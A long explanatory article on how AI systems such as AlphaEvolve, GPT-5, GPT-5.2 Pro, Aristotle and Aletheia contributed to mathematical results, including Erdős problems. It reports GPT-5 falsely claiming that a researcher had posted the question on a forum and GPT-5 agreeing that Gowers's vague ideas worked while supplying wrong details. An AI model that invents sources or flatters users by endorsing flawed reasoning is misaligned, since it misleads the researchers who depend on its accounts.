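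METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a 2026 survey from a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, quotes this reply alongside similar claims about other systems. The survey warns that a generic prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problems, training the system and verifying the solutions. The reply is right about cost, which matters a great deal for estimating how many minor results such a system can produce. But it doesn't show that AlphaEvolve could have chosen the problems or designed the scores, because people did both before each search began.

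In one case, though, the search helped the team that had set it up find a mistake in their own reasoning. They were studying an inequality about polynomials whose roots add up to zero. The inequality contains two constants, and the team believed they knew exactly which pairs of constants make it true. They asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this by finding polynomials that ruled out all the other pairs, but it failed to rule out some of them. The team saw their mistake when they examined the polynomials it had found. Part of their argument needed real roots that all had the same absolute value, and an odd number of such roots can't add up to zero. For instance, if three numbers are each 1 or −1, their sum is always odd. The team proposed two stronger inequalities instead, which a mathematician named Tang later proved.

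### Better numbers and reusable ideas

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but would have taken people too much time and effort. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. Most of its improvements are therefore minor, and many only improve a number.

One example is a problem about how flat a certain kind of function can be. AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound from 0.88922 to 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Boyer and Li then independently reached 0.901564 with a different optimisation method. When the team ran AlphaEvolve for longer, it found that methods like Boyer and Li's worked well, and it eventually reached 0.961. The function that gives this bound has 50,000 steps and is so irregular that it is hard to plot. The extra sphere in 11 dimensions and the tighter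 packing of cubes were similar improvements.

Other searches gave people an idea they could use elsewhere. The arithmetic Kakeya problem asks how much information one weighted sum of two random numbers can contain, given limits on the information in several other weighted sums. AlphaEvolve improved one known bound only in the eighth decimal place and another from 1.61226 to 1.668. The best examples it found looked like bell curves on a grid, which suggested a general construction. The team used that construction to prove how a whole family of these bounds behaves. The size of a numerical improvement is therefore a poor guide to how much mathematicians can learn from it.

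For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve produced a promising construction from complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse. The team replaced them with simpler surfaces and added some random choices, which gave a better construction than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous best. Tao wrote a separate paper about each of these two problems. In both cases, people recognised what was useful in the output and turned it into a theorem.

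For a related problem about *Kakeya sets*, which contain a line in every direction, AI systems did more of this work. AlphaEvolve was scored on many primes at once, which favored general patterns. Google's Deep Think then proved a formula for the size of the sets, and AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, translated one of the proofs into Lean. The improvement was small. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so people had to check it by hand.

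### What has followed since 2025

METR looked at seven numerical measures of progress, including the strength of a chess program and the compression of a large text file, and found no clear acceleration by August 2026. We might expect faster progress on such measures if scored search is cheap and works on many problems. METR calls the result "somewhat of a puzzle", because Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported in January that they advanced the frontier on all five optimisation problems they attempted, at trivial cost. One possible explanation is that AI companies keep their best improvements secret. AlphaEvolve's results suggest another, that gains come most easily on problems that few people have spent much time optimising.

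General-purpose models have also begun to help find the kinds of objects AlphaEvolve was built to look for. A *Hadamard matrix* is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Liu reports that Alpöge, Voinov and Reynolds-Haertle announced in August 2026 that, with help from Claude, they had found Hadamard matrices of all twelve sizes below 2,000 for which none was known. The smallest has 668 rows, a size that had been the smallest unsolved case since 2005.

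The larger change has been in problems that have no score. Romera-Paredes and colleagues said in 2023 that proving theorems was outside FunSearch's scope because it was unclear how to score an unsuccessful proof in a way that would guide the search. Newer language models can write whole proofs without such a score. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) credits OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Pro models with resolving many Erdős problems. It also offers a new set of unsolved problems for testing such models. A program checks each answer to these problems, as in FunSearch, and no formal proof is required.

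## GPT-5 in 2025: one small new proof and ten old ones

At the start of 2025, people could still argue that language models had never discovered anything. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel found this puzzling, because the models had memorised nearly everything people have written, and he thought a person with that much knowledge would surely notice connections that others had missed. The researcher Cole Wyeth went further, claiming that language models could not do novel research. Abram Demski, who works on AI safety, thought this might be wrong and publicly asked for counterexamples. He wanted insights that had helped a scientific or mathematical project and did not seem to come from the model's training data.

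One example came from the immunologist Derya Unutmaz. He asked OpenAI's o1-pro how to stop T cells, a type of immune cell, from becoming exhausted when they attack solid tumours, and told it to draw inspiration from Battle Royale video games. Its ideas included exposing the cells to gradually harder challenges. It also suggested that existing therapies might exhaust the cells by stimulating them too often. Unutmaz was amazed, but the person who passed on his report admitted to lacking the expertise to judge whether the idea was new.

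Sceptics replied that a single example would prove little, since even a random word generator will eventually print an insight. They wanted to know whether models could produce and recognise insights by themselves at least as often as human scientists do. One researcher reported that models rarely gave him or her useful insights, and only after he or she had done about 90% of the work of setting up the problem. Another said that if you give a model enough hints about the answer you favour and it offers ten solutions, one of them will sound right.

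Demski pointed out that this claim differed from Wyeth's, which a single real example would refute. Testing a claim about the rate of insights requires counting failures too. The sceptics also asked why the examples came from biology and medicine, where ideas are hard to check, rather than from mathematics. One reply was that mathematics has fewer easy discoveries left, because people can try out ideas without expensive experiments and so have already taken the subject much further.

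### A larger step for gradient descent

In August 2025 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent paper and asked it to improve the main theorem without adding assumptions. A revised version of the paper already contained the best possible theorem, so he could see how close the model came. He describes the test in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, a collection of case studies by Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025).

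The theorem is about *gradient descent*, a standard method for finding the lowest point of a function. At each step, the method works out the slope at the current point x and moves downhill by the slope times a fixed number η, called the step size:

- new x = x − η × (slope at x)

The functions in the theorem are *convex*, which means they curve upwards like a valley or run straight. They are also *L-smooth*, which means the slope changes by at most L when x changes by 1, so a large L allows a sharply curved valley.

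The simplest example is f(x) = Lx²/2, which has slope Lx. Each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηL. Suppose L is 1 and we start at x = 4. With a step size of η = 0.5, we move to 2 and then 1, and with η = 1 we reach the minimum in one step. With η = 1.5 we overshoot to −2 and then to 1, but get closer each time. With η = 2 we jump between 4 and −4 forever, and with any larger step size we move further away each time. If L were 10, each step size would have to be ten times smaller to have the same effect, which is why mathematicians state the limits as multiples of 1/L.

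We can also plot the value of f after each step. This plot is convex if each drop is no larger than the one before it. Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani (2025), in *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?*, asked which step sizes guarantee this. They worried that a plot could level off before a sharp drop and mislead someone into stopping too early.

In our example, each step multiplies f by (1 − ηL)², so the drops shrink for every step size below 2/L. Barzilai and colleagues used a function that behaves differently. It equals x²/2 up to x = 1 and then continues as the straight line x − 1/2, so L is again 1. The table shows what happens if we start at x = −1.8.

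| Step size | Value at start | After one step | After two steps | First drop | Second drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.62 | 0.405 | 0.101 | 1.215 | 0.304 |
| 1.75 | 1.62 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 1.9 | 1.62 | 1.12 | 0.039 | 0.50 | 1.081 |

With a step size of 1.9, the first step crosses the valley and ends on the straight part, not much lower than it began. The slope there is gentler than it would be on a full parabola, so the second step doesn't overshoot as far and lands near the bottom, making the second drop larger than the first. At 1.75 the two drops are equal.

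The first version of the paper, by Barzilai and Shamir alone, appeared in March 2025. It proved that the plot is always convex for step sizes up to 1/L and can fail to be convex above 1.75/L, but left the range in between open. GPT-5 Pro produced a proof for step sizes up to 1.5/L after about 17 minutes. By then, the revised version from April, with Zamani as a third author, had already settled the question by proving convexity up to 1.75/L.

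GPT-5's proof is short. In one variable, let g₀ and g₁ be the slopes at the first two points, and let D₀ and D₁ be the first two drops. Standard facts about convex L-smooth functions give three inequalities:

- D₀ ≥ ηg₀g₁ + (g₀ − g₁)²/(2L)
- D₁ ≤ ηg₁²
- ηg₀(g₀ − g₁) ≥ (g₀ − g₁)²/L

Subtracting the second from the first gives a lower bound on D₀ − D₁ that contains the term ηg₁(g₀ − g₁). If we write g₁ as g₀ − (g₀ − g₁) and apply the third inequality, we get:

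- D₀ − D₁ ≥ (3/(2L) − η)(g₀ − g₁)²

The right-hand side cannot be negative when η is at most 1.5/L, so the second drop is no larger than the first. The same argument works for every later pair of drops and for any number of variables. The proof in the revised paper raises the limit to 1.75/L by also comparing the first point directly with the third and weighting the inequalities so that the leftover terms form a square.

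### How much was new?

GPT-5 probably did not copy its proof. Bubeck chose a paper that he considered too recent to be in the training data, and he checked the record of the model's reasoning for web searches. Also, a model with access to the revised paper would probably have given 1.75/L, but GPT-5 used a different argument and reached a weaker bound.

However, only the proof was new, because the revised paper already implied the theorem. People had also asked the question, supplied a proof for the model to improve and shown that no limit above 1.75/L was possible. Bubeck estimates that some experts could have found GPT-5's improvement in a few hours and that most would have needed a few days. The proof is enough to challenge the claim that language models could do nothing novel, but a single trial is weak evidence of how often they could. Bubeck says that this was the first paper he tried,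 so he did not select it after a series of failures.

Bubeck adds that internal OpenAI models, which could reason for a few hours, found the 1.75/L limit from the question alone. That would be stronger evidence, since those models did not have the earlier proof. But he does not print the models' proof, so readers cannot compare it with the published one.

A similar test in physics supports the sceptics' point about groundwork. Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at OpenAI and Vanderbilt University, asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole. The model wrongly answered that the equation had only trivial ones. In a new session, Lupsasca first asked about a simpler equation for flat space, and the model then solved the original problem. He knew the right answer because he had worked it out himself, but someone who did not know it might have accepted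 the first reply.

### Ten solutions that already existed

In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, noticed that number 339 on Bloom's list of Erdős problems seemed too approachable to be unsolved. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he put it into ChatGPT, and the response identified a published solution.

Problem 339 is about sets of whole numbers that generate all the others by addition. The square numbers are an example, because every positive whole number is a sum of at most four of them. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether the sums of exactly four *different* squares must make up a positive fraction of all whole numbers, and likewise for any other set of this kind. The question was one of many in a 100-page paper that about 700 later works cite, and a person would have needed a very long time to go through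 them all.

Sawhney then worked with Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had taken leave from his university to work at OpenAI. They gave GPT-5 a link to or a screenshot of every problem that the website listed as open, and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress. They ran many of these searches in parallel and used GPT-5 to filter the responses. Bubeck and colleagues report that the searches found published solutions to ten problems, notable partial results on ten more, and a misprint in the statement of another problem.

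The trouble came from how OpenAI staff described this work. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them "open for decades". Many readers took "found" to mean that GPT-5 had solved the problems itself.

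Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). He explained that "open" on his website meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". The Decoder reports that the OpenAI researchers deleted most of the posts and admitted their mistake.

Sawhney and Sellke had asked GPT-5 for published solutions, and it gave them references, which they found generally accurate and easy to verify. It was people who claimed this successful search was a discovery. Some critics then understated what GPT-5 had done. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that it had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own", although it had given references for them.

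### Why the search was still useful

Mathematicians waste time on problems when they don't know that someone has already solved them. As a graduate student, Sawhney worked on Erdős problem 490 and recommended it to other students. He eventually found the solution in a 1976 paper with the uninformative title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

Keyword searches often fail because different authors describe the same idea in different words. Problem 515 concerns integrals of certain functions along paths that go to infinity. GPT-5 found that a 1984 paper had solved it by proving a more general theorem about a different class of functions. That paper does not mention Erdős or his question. Someone then had to confirm that the paper's definitions covered the functions in the problem, and GPT-5 helped by pointing to the relevant passages.

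A solution to problem 1043 had been published but was very easy to miss. The problem concerns the region of the complex plane where a polynomial with leading coefficient 1 has absolute value at most 1. For the polynomial f(z) = z, this region is a disc of radius 1, whose projection onto any straight line has length 2. Erdős and two co-authors asked whether the region always has a projection of length at most 2 onto some line. Christian Pommerenke answered no in 1961, with an example whose projections are all longer than 2.386. But he did so in a brief comment between two theorems, and most of the argument was in an earlier paper in German. GPT-5 found the comment and translated and explained the German proofs.

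In one case GPT-5 added an easy deduction of its own, which an ordinary search engine would not have made. Problem 750 is about networks that need infinitely many colours if no two linked points may share a colour. Part of the question is whether some such network lets us pick, from any m points, almost m/2 with no links between them. GPT-5 found a paper with a slightly different result, about networks in which we can always discard a small fraction of the m points and divide the rest into two groups with no links inside either group. GPT-5 observed that the larger group is then the set we want.

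A search can also lead people to new results. Nikita Zhivotovskiy of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues had proved an unpublished theorem about representing a large set by a few of its points. He asked GPT-5 what similar results existed, and it pointed to a paper from 2000 about choosing between options with several competing objectives. The paper looked unrelated at first, but after working through its proof, the team saw that it dealt with nearly the same question, which led them to extend their theorem.

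Gowers found GPT-5 helpful in a similar way. He wanted to know whether a certain set of functions was compact, which would help him prove that a sequence converged. In 22 seconds, GPT-5 gave him a proof based on a lemma he had never heard of, which he thinks saved him one to three hours. But when he offered vaguer ideas, it tended to reply that they worked and supply details that proved wrong on closer inspection. In November 2025 Gowers compared the model to a knowledgeable supervisor whose suggestions help a student but do not earn co-authorship. He did not think that models were yet likely to produce the main idea for solving a difficult problem. GPT 5.6 Pro went well beyond this when he used it the following year.

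When OpenAI announced the collection of case studies in November, it listed literature review separately from new proofs. The collection contains four new mathematical results, which Bubeck and colleagues call "modest in scope". One solves Erdős problem 848 by combining an idea from GPT-5 with earlier suggestions by three people on Bloom's website.

These results did not settle the question about rates that sceptics had raised at the start of the year. In Scientific American's *What Does GPT-5 Have to Say about Black Holes, Math Puzzles*, the computer scientist Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, who was not involved in the work, noted that the case studies lack the detail needed to repeat them and do not test what other approaches would have achieved. He still considered the models' help with research "miles ahead" of what was possible a year earlier.

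### Telling a new proof from a found one

In October, people mistook references from GPT-5 for new proofs. The opposite happened to the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan when they asked GPT-5 about a coding theory problem they had been curious about for years.

We can state their problem in terms of networks on the same n points. The aim is to find the smallest number of networks such that, for every group of two or more points, at least one network has an odd number of links inside the group. With three points, one network that links every pair is enough, because each pair contains one link and the whole group contains three. Four points require two networks, because a single network would have to link every pair, and the whole group would then contain six links, which is even. The second network could consist of a single link.

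GPT-5 first produced several faulty arguments that the answer was about n. It also falsely claimed that one of the researchers had asked the question on a public forum and received that answer. When the researchers challenged it, it gave a correct and elegant proof that at least n/2 networks, rounded down, are necessary. They then found a construction that needs only that many, and believed they had a new theorem. They soon learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the same result nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's half of the proof was identical to his.

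Bubeck and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 reproduced Alon's proof without recognising its source. This is the most likely explanation, though GPT-5 could also have worked out the argument independently, since in other attempts it set the problem up correctly but proved only weaker bounds. Either way, the theorem was not new, and the researchers could not have learned this by checking the proof, because the proof was correct.

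Experts can also overlook existing proofs, even their own. The *First Proof* team first tried its unpublished questions on language models to make sure that the training data contained no answers. But Scientific American reports that people soon found a partial proof for one of the questions online. The mathematician Martin Hairer had chosen the question and had forgotten that the proof was on an old version of his website.

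Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on Tao, describe a range between copying and discovery. At one end, a model reproduces a solution from its training data. Further along, it combines known theorems in a way that can count as legitimate research. They admit that a particular solution can be hard to place on this range, even with a carefully controlled test. Bubeck's step-size test was unusually easy to judge because, unlike most open problems, it had a recent human proof to compare with the model's.

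Mathematicians can at least look harder for earlier solutions before they call a result new. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports Tao's warning that several AI solutions to "open" problems had been announced before someone found the solution already in print. After Sawhney and Sellke's work, Bloom, Tao and others began to post failed searches on the Erdős website too. If several language models cannot find an earlier solution, one is less likely to exist, though it still may. It also helps to make the search a separate task. When GPT-5 Pro was asked about Guruswami and Gopalan's question again, this time for anything it knew about the problem, it gave the answer and named Alon's paper.

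## Erdős Problem 728: a first autonomous solution

In January 2026 two AI systems solved Erdős problem 728, and this time nobody found an earlier solution in print. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro worked out the argument, and Harmonic's Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof. Liu calls the problem "open but minor" and notes that known methods were enough to solve it. The solution attracted attention because the systems seemed to have done all the mathematics themselves. Sothanaphan, a software engineer active on Bloom's website, recorded the proof and the events around it, so we can check in detail whether they did.

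### The question and its repair

The factorial n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. For example, 6! × 7! = 10!, although 6 + 7 is 3 more than 10. In 1968 Erdős published a problem about how much larger than n the sum a + b can be when a!b! divides n! exactly. He proved that this excess is at most a fixed multiple of log n, the natural logarithm, which grows so slowly that it is only about 230 when n = 10¹⁰⁰.

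Counting factors of 2 shows where the logarithm comes from. The number of factors of 2 in n! is n minus the number of 1s in the binary form of n. If a!b! divides n!, it can't have more factors of 2 than n! does, so the excess a + b − n is at most the number of binary 1s in a and b together, minus the number in n. For a = 6, b = 7 and n = 10, the binary forms are 110, 111 and 1010, so the limit is 2 + 3 − 2 = 3, which equals the excess. Since a and b each have at most about log₂ n binary digits, for large n the excess can't be much more than 2 log₂ n, or about 2.9 log n.

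Erdős, Graham and colleagues (1975), in *On the prime factors of (2n choose n)*, asked about a looser condition, which became problem 728:

- a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!

The new factor on the right-hand side is the factorial of the excess, which makes the condition easier to satisfy. The question is how large the excess can be with this factor included.

As worded on Bloom's website, the question has trivial solutions. If a = b = n, for example, the excess is n and both sides equal n! × n!, so the condition always holds. People on the site therefore had to work out what Erdős had probably meant. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, a statement of the problem in Lean, rules these solutions out by requiring the excess to lie between C₁ log n and C₂ log n, for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂. Sothanaphan's version also keeps a and b between εn and (1 − ε)n for a fixed ε below one half. GPT-5.2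 Pro and Aristotle proved that infinitely many choices of a, b and n meet these conditions for every choice of the constants.

Part of this was already known. The published solutions to Erdős's 1968 problem contain examples in which a!b! divides n! and the excess is a small multiple of log n. Anything that divides n! also divides n!(a + b − n)!, so the same examples settle problem 728 when C₁ and C₂ are small. The new theorem covers every pair of constants, which such examples can't do because the excess is at most about 2.9 log n without the extra factor (a + b − n)!.

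### Turning factorials into carries

The proof considers only one family of examples. It sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that the excess is k. The condition becomes:

- (m + k)! m! divides (2m)! k!

If we divide both sides by m! m! k!, we get a simpler condition:

- C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m)

Here C(N, r) is the number of ways to choose r objects from N, which equals N!/(r!(N − r)!). For m = 5 and k = 2, the two numbers are C(7, 2) = 21 and C(10, 5) = 252. Since 252 = 12 × 21, the condition holds, and 7! × 5! divides 10! × 2!. For m = 4 and k = 2, they are C(6, 2) = 15 and C(8, 4) = 70, and 15 does not divide 70.

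The second example fails because 15 has a factor of 3 and 70 does not. In general, one number divides another if no prime appears more often in the first number's factorization than in the second's, so we can treat each prime separately. Ernst Kummer proved in the nineteenth century that a prime p appears in the factorization of C(2m, m) as many times as we carry when we add m to itself in base p.

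In base 3, for example, 5 is written 12, meaning one 3 and two 1s. When we add 12 to itself, 2 + 2 makes 4, so we write 1 and carry 1. Then 1 + 1 plus the carry makes 3, so we write 0 and carry again. We carried twice, so 3 appears twice as a factor of 252, which is 9 × 28. The table compares the carries with what each example needs.

| m | Prime p | m in base p | Carries in m + m | Times p appears in C(m + 2, 2) | Enough carries? |
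|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 12 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 11 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

We also need to limit how often p appears in C(m + k, k). This number is (m + 1)(m + 2)…(m + k) divided by k!, the product of the numbers from 1 to k. Any run of k consecutive numbers contains at most one more multiple of p than the run from 1 to k does, and the same is true for multiples of p², p³ and so on. Each power of p that divides some number from m + 1 to m + k therefore contributes at most one factor of p to C(m + k, k). If the highest such power is p^V, then p appears in C(m + k, k) at most V times. So it is enough to find an m for which every prime p produces at least V carries.

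### Why most large numbers work

When a prime p is larger than 2k, doubling m in base p always produces enough carries. Suppose k = 2, p = 7 and m = 47. Then m + 2 is 49, or 7², so V is 2. In base 7, 47 is written 65. Both digits are more than half of 7, so doubling the number produces the two carries required. The same happens for every p larger than 2k, because a number just below a multiple of a high power of p must end in large digits, and each of them produces a carry.

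For primes up to 2k, the proof relies on the digits of a typical number looking random. For example, if m is near 10¹⁰⁰ and k = 2,300 (about ten times log m), then m has about 333 digits in base 2. Usually about half of them are 1s, so doubling m produces roughly 166 carries. One of the 2,300 numbers after m must be divisible by 2¹¹, and one is quite likely to be divisible by a slightly higher power of 2, but a multiple of 2¹⁶⁷ is extremely unlikely. In a prime base near 4,600, m has about 28 digits and doubling it produces about 14 carries, while usually none of the 2,300 numbers is divisible by the square of the prime.

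An m can still fail if it has unusually few large digits in some base, or if an unusually high power of some prime divides one of the next k numbers. The proof counts the numbers between M and 2M that fail in either way for at least one prime up to 2k, and their share of the total shrinks as M grows. Some m must therefore avoid every failure, and k can be any chosen multiple of log M. The proof shows that such an m exists without constructing one.

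### January 2026

Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at the University of Cambridge, ran the two systems. He had met Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, on an online server about AI in the summer of 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the two began giving GPT-5.2 batches of Erdős problems in December. It made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so Barreto learned to reword the prompts, "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is". Price would ask for a solution, give it to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeat this until the solution looked workable.

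On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 and said he believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved fully autonomously. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time this had happened to him, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

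He announced a proof for problem 728 on 4 January. GPT-5.2 Pro had written an informal argument, and Aristotle had translated it into Lean. The Decoder reports that the argument contained some minor errors, which Aristotle fixed without help. A Harmonic employee, commenting in cod1r's discussion *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI*, said that Aristotle can follow a proof in English and, if the proof is correct, has a good chance of translating it into Lean.

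The Lean proof could not show whether Barreto had solved the right problem, because the question on the website was still vague. Participants discussed what Erdős had intended and decided that the proof covered only part of it. On 5 January Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they had agreed on. The model supplied a new argument for it, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof of the full result.

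Some people then thought the second argument relied on a person's mathematical observation, which would have meant the result was not autonomous. Barreto said he had given the model no such observation. Tao supported the claim of autonomy, and the others accepted it. KoishiChan, a participant who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI systems had supposedly solved, searched the literature for an earlier solution to this one and found none.

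### A known method and a fast rewrite

Tao said that month that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously" after some feedback on the first attempt. He considered this a genuine increase in capability over recent months. He also said that it fitted a pattern of AI systems solving Erdős problems with existing methods, and that people had found similar results with similar proofs. He thought the problem's faulty wording helped explain why nobody had published a solution, since the site's community had worked out a sensible version only in the previous few months.

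The closest earlier work was by the mathematician Carl Pomerance. In 2015 he used carries and the apparent randomness of digits to show that, for any fixed k, m + k divides C(2m, m) for almost every m. When people from the website asked him about problem 728, he answered on 11 January that he could get a similar result by modifying his old proof. The modification needed one extra lemma, the same limit on how often p can appear in C(m + k, k) that the AI proof uses. He soon wrote a short note with the details.

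Pomerance's reply suggests that an expert could have solved the problem earlier if asked a clear version of it. This makes the result weaker evidence that AI can overcome mathematical difficulty, but it is still evidence that AI can find and adapt a suitable method, because GPT-5.2 Pro had to recognise that this approach would work, let k grow with m, and handle every prime at once. We can't tell whether Pomerance's paper was in the model's training data, but the paper did not contain the solution.

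Tao was less interested in the solution than in how quickly people could write and rewrite explanations of it. Producing even one readable manuscript normally takes a lot of time. Several people used AI tools to turn the Lean file into ordinary mathematics, fill gaps and add references. The Decoder quotes Tao calling an early version "still somewhat clunky and 'AI' in feel", though he thought it good enough to convey the main ideas. After further revisions, he judged it close to an acceptable standard for a research paper.

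Sothanaphan's account supports Tao's point but also shows that the rewriting still needed people. Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle again to get a simpler Lean proof, and Sothanaphan used ChatGPT to extract a readable version. ChatGPT wrote much of the text, but Sothanaphan rewrote significant parts and checked everything by hand, about as carefully as he would check his own work before submitting it to a journal.

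The rewriting also improved the mathematics. Tao noticed that the argument works for much larger k than the problem requires, up to about e^(c√log n) for a small constant c. The original proof counted only digits large enough to cause a carry on their own. In base 3, only the digit 2 does this, so the proof used only a third of the digits. But a 1 also produces a carry if it receives one from the digit to its right, as happened when we doubled 12 in base 3. With ChatGPT's help, Sothanaphan included these extra carries and found that about half of all positions produce a carry. This allowed any c below √(log 2), or about 0.833, in line with Pomerance's note. With c = 0.8 and m near 10¹⁰⁰, the formula gives a k of about 190,000, although log m is only 230.

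AI systems also solved problem 729 on 10 January and problem 401 on 11 January, again autonomously, according to Sothanaphan. Both problems are closely related to 728, and people soon noticed that small changes to the same argument solve them. Sothanaphan wrote a general theorem that implies all three solutions, so they may not be three separate signs of mathematical ability.

### Problem 397 and the difference between autonomous and new

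Another Erdős problem that GPT-5.2 Pro solved that month shows that a solution can be autonomous without being new. Problem 397 is about *central binomial coefficients*, the numbers C(2m, m) that also appear in the proof for 728. It asks whether there are infinitely many ways to make a product of different central binomial coefficients equal to another such product that shares none of them. One example is:

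- C(4, 2) × C(12, 6) × C(98, 49) = C(6, 3) × C(8, 4) × C(100, 50)

This belongs to an infinite family. For any whole number a from 2 upwards, let c = 8a² + 8a + 1. Then:

- C(2a, a) × C(4a + 4, 2a + 2) × C(2c, c) = C(2a + 2, a + 1) × C(4a, 2a) × C(2c + 2, c + 1)

The example above is the case a = 2, where c is 49. A formula like this takes some ingenuity to find but only a few lines of algebra to check.

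Neel Somani, a software engineer, gave the problem to GPT-5.2 Pro and then used Aristotle to write the solution in Lean. eWeek's *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem* reported that Tao had accepted the proof and called the result a milestone. *OpenAI GPT 5.2 cracks Erdős math problem in 15 minutes* (Çelebi, 2026) described the proof as original. But Liu notes that the problem had appeared in 2012 as Problem 3 on the first day of China's team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

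The model may have seen a solution to the test question during training, or it may have found one independently. Either way, nobody had to help with the mathematics, but the problem was not unsolved, since school students had already faced it in an exam. For problem 728, the claim of a discovery depends as much on KoishiChan's search as on Aristotle's proof, and a later search could still overturn that claim.

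### How autonomous was the solution to 728?

If Barreto's account is accurate, the solution to problem 728 counts as an autonomous result. GPT-5.2 Pro supplied both arguments, and Aristotle corrected and formalised them. Barreto wrote the prompts, passed text from one system to the other and asked for the extension. A harness could do much of this work, and Quanta Magazine compares Price's checking routine to the harnesses that AI companies built to automate the same steps.

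The case that the solution was autonomous is also stronger because the people who ran the systems were not experts who might have slipped in the key idea. Price says he doesn't understand enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets from language models. With 728, he and Barreto could rely on Lean to check the steps of the proof, but they still needed other people to decide what it should prove.

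That decision is the main reason to keep Tao's "more or less". When Barreto went back to GPT-5.2 Pro on 5 January, he could tell it which statement to prove, thanks to the discussion on the website, but he did not tell it how to prove it. A student who received the same feedback from a supervisor would still get credit for the proof, but the supervisor would have done part of the research. It takes a minute to notice that a = b = n makes the original question trivial. Choosing a better question is harder because it has to be one Erdős would have cared about, and knowing his earlier work on a!b! and n! helps with that.

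Without this help, a system that treated any valid Lean proof as success would have stopped at the one Aristotle had produced by 4 January, which solved only part of the problem. Similarly, in November Aristotle had proved a weaker version of problem 124. A fully autonomous researcher would have needed to notice that the question was faulty, work out a better one and recognise that its first proof did not answer the new question. Nobody tested whether GPT-5.2 Pro could do this, because people on the website did it first.

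People had also decided which attempts deserved attention. Barreto and Price had tried many problems and had already announced at least one old solution as new, so their success with 728 doesn't show how often their method works. Other Erdős results from this period involved more human mathematics. Tao wrote a post sorting them by how people and AI shared the work. It includes collaborations in which AI tools proved key steps, as well as difficult papers in which people did most of the work and used AI for tasks such as code and references. According to The Decoder, Tao observed that the solutions tended to be simpler when AI did more of the work. He attributed this partly to selection, because people can run autonomous systems on large numbers of obscure problems, many of which have straightforward solutions.

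## Trials on many open problems: how many are solved

Unlike Barreto and Price, several teams have published how many problems they attempted as well as how many they solved. Their success rates range from 0% to 90%, partly because the problems were so different.

### Aletheia and the 700 open problems

From 2 to 9 December 2025, about a month before the solution to problem 728, Google DeepMind ran an agent called Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia uses Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's Gemini that reasons at length. A generator writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, a verifier looks for flaws, and a reviser corrects them if they are small. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) adds that Aletheia can search the web to check theorems and use outside tools for calculations. It can also report that it has no solution, which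 Google DeepMind (2026) considers a key feature because it saves researchers time.

The verifier is a language model, so it can approve a wrong proof. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for not relying on Lean instead. Very little of the research literature has been translated into Lean, so the model would have had far fewer known theorems to build on. Many of the problem statements are also faulty if read literally, so an expert would still have had to read each argument to check whether it answered the intended question.

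The verifier marked 212 answers as possibly correct. A group of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly narrowed these to 27. Specialists then examined those closely and consulted outside experts when they were unsure whether a solution was new.

Twelve of the 212 answers were impossible to grade, for example because the question was too open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally wrong even though the verifier had approved them. The remaining 63 were technically correct, but 50 of them solved a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one.

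Many of these misreadings came from ambiguous terms, because nobody had given Aletheia the definitions that Bloom's website uses. For instance, "convolution" can refer to different ways of combining two functions. One computes the value at 6 from pairs of numbers that add up to 6, and another from pairs that multiply to 6. In other cases Erdős or the website had left out a condition. Aletheia correctly solved a fairly hard version of problem 75 that the website had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts then pointed out that the paper had stated the problem wrongly.

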